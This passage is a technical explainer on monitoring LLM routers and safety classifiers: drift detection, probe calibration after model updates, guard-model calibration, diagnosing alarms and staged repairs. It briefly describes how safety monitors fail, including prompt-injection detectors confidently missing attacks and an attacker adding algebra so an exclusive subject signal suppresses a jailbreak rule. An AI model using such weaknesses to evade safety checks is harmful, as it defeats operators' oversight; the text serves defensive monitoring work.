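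A router's labels are usually yes or no, so the method would need an adaptation that Farran didn't test. For a score of 0.8, the monitor could draw a random number between 0.2 and 1 if the label is yes, and between 0 and 0.2 if it is no.

Neither PITMonitor nor the calibration chart has been tested on pairs of rules. An operator could run the chart on co-firings alone. If reviewers label 20 co-firings a day, the simulated delays of 28 to 43 labels would amount to about two days, plus the time reviewers take to label each co-firing. At a false-alarm chance of 0.5% per label, the chart would raise a false alarm about every ten days.

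### Small changes need many labels

Priye and colleagues show how hard it can be to detect a small change in the relation between queries and labels. They turned a share of confident, correct predictions into errors without changing the inputs. When they did this to 5% of those predictions, new labels let them restore accuracy to 91.3%, but the system then acted on only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no setting passed their test for 90% accuracy, so the system stopped acting on requests.

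Their monitor checked two signals at 40 points and received labels for 5% of traffic. It detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If these probes were ordinary requests, about 100 had labels, and the change would have added only two or three errors among them.

Suppose the error rate rises from its normal 5% to 7.5%. A CUSUM tuned to that rise gains about 0.0057 per label on average, so it needs roughly 1,200 labels to reach an alarm level of 7. If the operator labels 5% of traffic, that takes about 24,000 queries. A large service receives that many in under an hour, but reviewers still have to produce the labels.

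### When the model behind a signal changes

Some safety classifiers are probes, which read the internal activations of a language model. When the operator replaces the language model, the probe receives different inputs even if users send the same prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect on the probe's false-positive rate.

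They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless ones. Then they replaced the language model without changing the probe or its threshold. They tested 16 updates from one publicly available model to another and repeated two of these on a second set of prompts, which gave 18 cases. For each case they trained five probes and repeated the measurement on 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

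The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows five of the updates. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks prompts. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
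| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The factor of 17.4 is an average of the ratios in the individual divisions, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases.

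AUROC can stay the same while the false-positive rate jumps, because it depends only on how prompts rank and ignores the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but more harmful and harmless prompts reach the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. After an update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

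Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explain most of the change in the false-positive rate. From these two numbers, they reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests on their second group of updates. In the 22 tests where the rate had moved noticeably, they succeeded in 17, compared with 9 using the mean alone. The method explains the change but doesn't forecast it, because they took the mean and spread from the updated model's scores on the same prompts.

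Eight of the nine cases in the first group had a false-positive rate that at least doubled, compared with two of nine in the second. Most updates in the first group turned a base model into an instruct model, while those in the second mainly involved models that already followed instructions. But the two groups also differed in prompt format, so the results don't show which difference was responsible. All the models were open-weight and had at most 9 billion parameters.

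A separate experiment compared the effects of fine-tuning one model on general instructions and on each of two safety datasets. On a logarithmic scale, safety training moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as general instruction training did. One of the safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, but the other gave similar results. Each fine-tune was run only once, so this is weak evidence that updates meant to make a model safer are particularly likely to disrupt the calibration of classifiers that read it.

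*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe failure, in which a toxicity classifier also lost its ability to rank toxic text above non-toxic text. Artificial changes to the classifier's input embeddings reduced AUROC from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, no better than guessing, and raised the average calibration error from 1.2% to 22.6%. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence alone could easily have understated the problem.

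Sahoo and colleagues describe the change that broke the classifier as a turn of about 1 degree, but their own formula implies a much larger turn if the noise is random. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a small update. In Shire and Kim's tests with real updates, the ranking held up but the threshold no longer worked.

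### Checking an update on stored prompts

The operator can detect this kind of damage without new labels by keeping a set of harmless prompts and scoring them again with the updated model. The limit from the start of this section doesn't apply because the prompts and their labels haven't changed, so any change in the scores must come from the model.

Shire and Kim compared several ways to decide whether an update had done damage, which they defined as at least doubling or halving the false-positive rate. Their estimated-rate check takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the stored prompts' scores before and after the update. It assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and calculates

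estimated ratio = P(Z ≥ (T − μ₁)/σ₁) / P(Z ≥ (T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold, Z is a standard normal variable, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. The check flags the update if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. With a threshold that originally flagged 1%, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the mean is enough, because the estimated ratio is then about 2.1.

The ranking check uses criteria from Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well probes still rank prompts after an update. It flags an update if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, and it needs stored harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. The general shift test is the KS test described earlier, applied to the stored prompts' old and new scores. The results come from 156 tests on the first group of updates, which covered many layers of each model:

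| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Ranking (AUROC) | 1.9% | 100% |
| General shift (KS) | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The ranking check missed nearly all of the damage and flagged none of the 18 main cases. The KS test caught slightly more than the estimated-rate check but also flagged almost half of the harmless updates. With 1,000 prompts before and after, the KS test can detect a rise in the mean score as small as 0.16 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, such a rise increases the false-positive rate from 1% to about 1.5%, which doesn't count as damage here.

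Counting the stored prompts that reach the threshold worked about as well as using the estimated rate and is easier to explain. Both methods made some mistakes, partly because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on only about ten of them.

If the rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts under the updated model. In all nine cases of the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold takes one pass of 1,000 prompts through the model and no retraining. Tampering with the stored prompts could make the new threshold wrong, so the operator has to protect them.

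Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. Before the Mistral update in the first row of the table, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, it flagged 79.1% at the old threshold and 35.1% at the new one. An operator who can tolerate more false alarms may want a threshold between the two.

Unlabelled live traffic is a poor substitute for the stored prompts. Shire and Kim also tried choosing a new threshold that flagged the same share of live traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic at the time of the update, they made up most of the flagged traffic, so the new threshold was too high. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

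The same approach should work for a router's other signals, although nobody appears to have tested it. Before replacing an embedding model, the operator could score 10,000 stored queries with the old and new models and compare how many queries trigger two conflicting rules. If the count rose from 40 to 90, the new model would be the cause, since the queries were identical.

### How well calibrated guard models are

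Several of these methods assume that scores match observed frequencies. Measurements of guard models, which check prompts or answers for harmful content, suggest that this assumption is often poor. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, software groups predictions into bins by score, then averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

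*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard, the best calibrated of the guard models it compares. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in the same comparison, but their confidence was less reliable.

Adding another model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct doesn't solve the problem of calibration loss. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several such estimators on 13 datasets not used to train them. The best combination of guard and estimator had a calibration error of 0.206, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average.

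A low average error can also hide a serious failure. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured the calibration of three detectors for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a language model will read. On one test, a detector had a calibration error of 0.062 over all texts, which would pass an ordinary audit, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless texts. Because attacks made up only 7% of the total, they could have added at most about 0.07 to the overall error, even if every attack had scored zero.

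In every test with enough missed attacks to measure, these detectors' average confidence that the missed attacks were harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00. Lowering the threshold slightly would therefore catch few of them.

The same dilution would affect a pair of rules. If both rules fire on 0.4% of traffic, those queries can add at most 0.004 to a signal's overall calibration error, however wrong their scores are, so an operator has to measure calibration on those queries alone. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also cautions that the result depends on how the software chooses the bins. Even a useless signal can have no calibration error. If 1% of queries are about physics, a signal that gives every query a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but never fires.

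### Expected effects on co-firing

None of these studies measured co-firing between rules with different actions. The effects below are inferences from how the scores and thresholds work.

| Failure | Expected effect on the co-firing rate |
|---|---|
| Correct labels change but queries don't | None |
| Users ask about different subjects | Rises or falls, depending on how often the rules co-fire on the new subjects |
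| One class grows but looks the same | Moves towards the rate within that class |
| A model update raises the scores | Rises |
| A model update lowers the scores | Falls |
| Scores become more extreme on both sides of 0.5 | None if both thresholds are 0.5 |

A model update could greatly increase the co-firing rate. Two of the monitors in Karne's test each flag 1% of harmless prompts, and both flag 0.2%. If an update raised each monitor's rate to 15%, both would flag at least 2.25% of harmless prompts, about 11 times the old rate, unless their flags had become negatively correlated. Probes that read the same language model are particularly exposed, because one update changes the inputs to both. If the update affected only one monitor, the co-firing rate could not exceed the other's 1%.

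Scores that become too extreme can change the router's decisions without changing the co-firing rate. If an update doubled the log-odds of both scores on the tunnelling query, the mathematics score would rise from 0.52 to 0.54 and the science score from 0.89 to 0.98. Both signals would still fire at a threshold of 0.5, but the gap between them would grow from 0.37 to about 0.44, so the query would count as soft shadowing at a margin of 0.4. With thresholds of 0.8, the co-firing rate could also rise, because any score previously above 0.67 would now reach 0.8.

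Correcting scores for a change in class proportions can also create conflicts. If a class grows from 1% to 10% of traffic, the correction raises a score of 0.083 to 0.5. If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.5, the signal starts firing on every query with an uncorrected score between 0.083 and 0.5, including some that already trigger another rule.

A falling co-firing rate can be misleading. After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the probe flagged about a twentieth as many harmless prompts as before, so its conflicts with other rules on harmless traffic would have nearly disappeared. This would look like an improvement on a dashboard, but the probe also missed half of the harmful prompts it used to catch.

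## Responding to an alarm

An alarm on a pair of rules shows that they fire together more often than before, but not why. Users may be sending different queries, somebody may have changed a classifier or edited the policy, or the logging may be faulty. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning systems, warns that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue. Finding the cause first can also spare the operator needless retraining.

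A wrong first guess about the cause of an alarm can waste hours, as it did during an outage at Cloudflare (2025). The company's network gives each request a bot score, which customers use in rules that block bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate rows into a file that the scoring model reads. The newer version of the network's software crashed, while the older version gave every request a score of zero, so rules against bots also blocked many legitimate visitors. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers at first suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers weren't confident of the cause until about 13:37. Rescoring a stored set of ordinary requests on the older software would have ruled out the traffic as the cause, because those requests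 would also have scored zero.

### Finding the cause

Each of the four causes has a comparison that isolates it:

| Cause | What to compare | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logging fault | Number of records with an independent count of requests, and stored firings with firings recomputed from the scores | The figures disagree |
| Edited policy | New traffic under the old and new policies, using the same stored scores | The old policy gives a lower co-firing rate |
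| Changed classifier or underlying model | The same stored queries, scored by the old and new models | More of them co-fire with the new model |
| New traffic mix | Old and new queries, both under the old model and policy | The new queries co-fire more often |

The logging check should come first because the other comparisons rely on the records. If the store lost half of the records of requests on which neither rule fired, the measured co-firing rate would nearly double. Comparing the number of records with the number of requests would reveal the loss, but recomputing the firings wouldn't, because every surviving record would be correct.

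Replaying the old policy is the next easiest check, because it needs only arithmetic on stored scores. Testing for a changed classifier takes more work, since the operator has to keep the text of some queries and a working copy of the old model. If a provider has withdrawn the old model, the operator can still rescore old queries with the new model and compare the results with the stored scores, but can't score new queries with the old one.

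An operator may also not know that anything has changed. vLLM Semantic Router's *Upgrade and Rollback* advises against running the version labelled "latest" in production because, unlike a numbered release, it changes whenever the developers add code to the main branch.

Two causes can occur together. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, describe how to divide a change among its causes by swapping old and new parts of a system. They outline the approach without testing it, but it is easy to apply to a pair of rules. In this invented example, the traffic and the science classifier have both changed:

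| Co-firing rate | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old traffic | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| New traffic | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The rate has risen by 1 percentage point. If the operator swaps the classifier first, the classifier accounts for 0.2 points and the traffic for 0.8. If the operator swaps the traffic first, the classifier accounts for 0.6 points and the traffic for 0.4. Shapley values, one of the methods that Leest and colleagues suggest, average over the two orders, which gives 0.4 points to the classifier and 0.6 to the traffic.

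The individual figures are more useful than the averages for choosing a repair. Restoring the old classifier would lower the rate by 0.6 points, to 0.8%, because the new classifier raises the rate mostly on the new traffic. *TRACE* (2026) also separates the effects of new data and a new model, but it does so for a single model's error, and its guarantees cover only input shifts.

If the alarm comes from labelled audits, the correct labels may have changed too. *WATCH* (2025) checks for this with two parallel tests, one on the inputs alone and one that also uses the labels. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. If both do, the method attributes the alarms to an extreme shift in the inputs, so it could miss a simultaneous change in the labels.

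### Choosing a repair

A logging fault calls for a repair to the logging and no change to the policy. For the other causes, the operator has several options:

| Repair | When it fits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back | An update or edit caused the rise | Loses whatever the update improved |
| Move a threshold | A model update shifted a signal's scores | Trades false detections against missed ones, in every rule that uses the signal |
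| Recalibrate | Scores no longer match frequencies | Needs labels or reliable class proportions, and may change which rules fire |
| Write a rule for the overlap | Many queries belong to both categories | Adds a rule to maintain and sends all these queries to one place |
| Change priority | The wrong rule usually wins | Misroutes queries that the old winner handled correctly |
| Declare signals exclusive | Each query should have one main category | Hides the overlap from the monitor |
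| Retrain | The classifier fails on a new kind of query | Needs labels and computing time, and the operator has to check every threshold again |

Rolling back is usually the fastest of these. vLLM Semantic Router describes a deployment tool that keeps earlier revisions and can restore one with a single command. But a rollback doesn't help if only the traffic has changed.

Moving a threshold is nearly as quick, but it is easy to overestimate how much this helps. The table below has eight invented queries. Both signals have a threshold of 0.5, and mathematics has priority.

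| Query | Mathematics score | Science score | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnelling probability | 0.52 | 0.89 | Science |
| Period of a pendulum | 0.57 | 0.81 | Science |
| Eigenvalues of a spin matrix | 0.74 | 0.66 | Mathematics |
| Solving the heat equation | 0.68 | 0.71 | Mathematics |
| Proof about prime numbers | 0.55 | 0.12 | Mathematics |
| Counting hands of cards | 0.58 | 0.08 | Mathematics |
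| Integral of sin(x) | 0.93 | 0.15 | Mathematics |
| Balancing a chemical equation | 0.21 | 0.90 | Science |

The signals co-fire on the first four queries, and the router sends the first two to the wrong model. If the operator raises the mathematics threshold to 0.6, the signals co-fire on only two queries, and the tunnelling and pendulum questions reach the science model. But the questions about prime numbers and cards no longer trigger any signal, so they go to the default model. The router therefore still misroutes two queries, and the mathematics signal detects three of the five mathematics questions instead of all five.

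The repair would look successful on a chart of the co-firing rate, because the new errors aren't co-firings. An audit of the repair therefore has to include queries that scored between the old and new thresholds and account for how common they are. If questions like those about primes and cards were ten times as common as questions like the first two, the new threshold would misroute ten times as many queries as the old one.

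The other repairs give different results on the same eight queries:

| Repair | Queries on which both signals fire | Misrouted queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Raise the mathematics threshold to 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Give science priority | 4 | 2 |
| Declare the signals exclusive, so the higher score wins | 0 | 1 |
| Send queries that fire both signals to a physics model | 4 | 0, if that model handles all four well |

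The most accurate repair here doesn't reduce co-firing, so an operator who adds a rule for the overlap should judge it by how often it picks a suitable model. The ranking is based on only eight queries, which makes it weak evidence about other traffic, but an operator can make the same table from a few hundred labelled queries and their stored scores.

Retraining makes sense when users send something that the classifier has never handled well. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a system that retrains a toxicity classifier after an alarm, using examples the classifier is likely to get wrong instead of a random sample. The training set is 35% toxic comments that the classifier would probably miss, 25% comments that attack people's identity, 25% harmless comments that it would probably flag, and 15% uncertain cases. Retraining on this set raised the share of toxic comments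 caught from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from a familiar source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a different dataset.

These were offline tests in which the correct labels were already available. The system also starts retraining when any monitor crosses a threshold, without first checking the cause. If a software fault distorted the monitors' readings, the system could retrain a classifier that was working properly.

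### Why safety rules need to stay separate

Declaring signals exclusive works for subjects because a query usually has one main subject. It is dangerous for a safety rule and a subject rule because a request can belong to both categories. For example, an algebra exercise with a hidden attack might score 0.92 for mathematics and 0.70 for jailbreaks.

If the two signals were exclusive, the router would keep only the mathematics signal and send the attack to the mathematics model. Passing the scores through a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 would reduce the jailbreak score from 0.70 to 0.10. An attacker could exploit this by adding more algebra to the prompt until the mathematics score suppressed the safety rule.

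The documentation for vLLM Semantic Router advises against grouping unrelated concepts that shouldn't compete. The software's limits on group membership also keep the jailbreak classifier out of a group of subjects. But an author could still make the mistake of building a safety signal from embeddings of known attacks and grouping it with embedding signals for ordinary topics, which the software would allow.

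A safer design checks for attacks first and applies the subject rules only to requests that pass. Liu and colleagues sketch this arrangement in their proposal for a stricter policy language. A feature request from July 2026 for vLLM Semantic Router proposes a similar principle, with safety and authorisation as hard constraints that preferences about cost or speed can't weaken. With this order, it is harmless for a jailbreak rule and a mathematics rule to co-fire as long as the jailbreak rule is right. If the jailbreak rule blocks too many real mathematics questions, the operator should improve its classifier or adjust its threshold, though a higher threshold will let more attacks through.

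### A tested loop from alarm to repair

*Regime-Conditional Verification*, published by Thiago Sandoval and Ufuk Topcu in August 2026, is the most complete test of a loop from alarm to repair. A single safety classifier labels each prompt and its response safe or unsafe, and their monitoring system estimates how likely each label is to conflict with the operator's written policy.

The system uses a separate estimator for each verdict because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. Each estimator is a small probe that reads the classifier's internal state. Sandoval and Topcu trained the probes on labels from a language model that applied the policy. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

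Across three classifiers and two datasets, these corrections caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had missed. The share of harmless items blocked rose by up to 7 percentage points in some cases and fell by up to 5.3 in others. Separate probes for the two verdicts matched the policy more closely than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

The monitor uses the same estimates and needs no labels. For each type of verdict, it counts how often the estimated chance of being correct falls below 50% and below 95%. It then checks for a lasting rise in either count, much as a CUSUM does. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm kept out of the probes' training. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items. Over the next 19,000, the share from the new category rose steadily from zero to 30%.

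The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten for each category. At the median alarm, 11.5% of incoming items came from the new category. This was about 7,300 items into the rise, after about 420 items from the category had arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without a new category. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would get about eight false alarms a day. A KS test on scores also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms on the 90 streams. The new monitor therefore detected the changes only slightly earlier, but its probes also provide something to repair.

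After an alarm, the operator labels 300 new items and uses them to update the probes. The operator then tests the update on a separate set of 300 labelled items, and accepts it if the share of unsafe items caught falls by no more than 5 percentage points from its level before the change and the share of harmless items blocked rises by no more than 5 points. If the update fails, the operator labels another 300 items, up to a total of 1,200. If it still fails, the operator retrains the classifier itself.

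Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in an accepted update, 64 of them on the first attempt. Episodes used a median of 600 labels, including those for the test, and a maximum of 1,500. When only the available data limited the number of labels, 87 episodes ended in an accepted update, but three that had passed under the smaller limit failed when the researchers drew different items.

An accepted update isn't necessarily an improvement. The updated probes caught more unsafe items than the old ones in 44 of the 79 episodes, the same number in 27, and fewer in 8. The median gain in the share caught was 1.4 percentage points. Each measurement of that share had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted drop, so some of the results were due to chance.

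Sandoval and Topcu retrained the classifier only once, after an episode in which 3,720 labels had produced no net gain. Training on 480 items took about six minutes on one graphics processor. Retraining raised the share of unsafe items that the classifier caught by itself from 76% to 83%, but also the share of harmless items blocked from 4.7% to 7.5%. Adding updated probes brought these figures to 79% and 3.1%. This combination met the standard on a larger test set, but so did the original classifier with updated probes. Retraining may therefore have been unnecessary, although it had looked necessary on the smaller test.

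The evidence covers less than a live service would need. The researchers tested the full loop on one classifier and one dataset, used English text, and injected each change on a fixed schedule. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal state.

The idea of separate estimators would also apply to pairs of rules, though nobody appears to have tried it. For a jailbreak rule and a coding rule, an operator could train one estimator on cases where both fired and the jailbreak rule took precedence, and another on cases where the coding rule did. Both estimators would need labels from that pair, which would be hard to collect for rules that rarely fire together.

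### Releasing the repair in stages

A repair is a policy edit, so it can cause new conflicts. Version 0.3 of the router gives policy versions three states, which vLLM calls shadow, activate and revert. In a staged release, the operator first runs the new policy in shadow on live queries, then activates it if the results are good and reverts to the old version if problems appear.

Shadow results can save labelling work, because reviewers only have to read queries that the two policies treat differently. Suppose a new threshold changes the action on 300 of 100,000 queries. The other 99,700 can't affect the comparison. If reviewers prefer the new action on 180 of the 300 and the old one on 60, with no preference on the rest, the new policy does better on a net 120 queries in 100,000.

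The operator may have to build this comparison from the router's records. When vLLM announced version 0.3, it listed policy replay and "what-if" routing among its plans for version 0.4. The July feature request also includes a proposal for comparing old and new policies before activation.

Shadow evaluation doesn't show how users respond to a different model, so a cautious operator activates the new policy on a small share of traffic first. This trial reveals little about rare conflicts. The coding and customer-support pair co-fires 200 times a day, so a trial on 5% of traffic would produce only about ten a day. For such pairs, the operator has to rely mainly on the shadow results.

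Teams should set the conditions for rolling back a release before it begins, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version. Cloudflare requires teams that release software to define in advance what counts as success or failure, how the release will proceed, and what to do if it fails. After the 2025 outages, Cloudflare extended gradual release, with monitoring and automatic rollback, to most configuration changes.

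Cloudflare also decided that when its system can't read a new configuration, it should keep using the last one that worked. If none is available, the system either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through. A router could likewise send queries to the default model when a subject signal fails, but blocking requests may be better when a safety signal fails.

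### Resetting the reference

After a successful repair, or after accepting a higher co-firing rate, the operator has to set a new normal rate and restart the detector's running total. If a new threshold lowers a pair's co-firing rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, a detector that still treats 0.4% as normal won't respond if the rate later returns to 0.4%. If the operator accepts a higher rate because more physics students use the service, a detector that still uses the old normal rate will keep raising alarms.

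If the repair changed only thresholds or rules, the operator can get the new rate immediately by replaying last month's stored scores. The operator should exclude records from any period with a logging fault.

Resetting the reference too readily makes a fault part of the normal rate against which the monitor compares new traffic. Suppose a pair's co-firing rate rises by 30% a month and the software resets the reference every month. A detector that responds only to a 50% rise may never raise an alarm, even though the rate would be almost five times its starting level after six months.

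Sandoval and Topcu's experiments show a version of this problem. They ran five sequences in which one new category of harm followed another. After each accepted repair, they added the latest category to the reference, at its share of traffic when the alarm went off. After the four repairs in the longest sequence, 54% of the reference came from the new categories, and the monitor raised no alarm when fraud appeared as the fifth category. Another sequence ended the same way, with material harm as the fourth category. The monitor had detected both categories in every run that started from a clean reference.

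Because there was no alarm, nobody labelled any items, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these last two changes had done harm. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the original reference and comparing live traffic with it from time to time, even after several resets. The operator can also label a small random sample of co-firings every week, even without an alarm, and keep the limit on the number of harmful conflicts the same when the reference changes.
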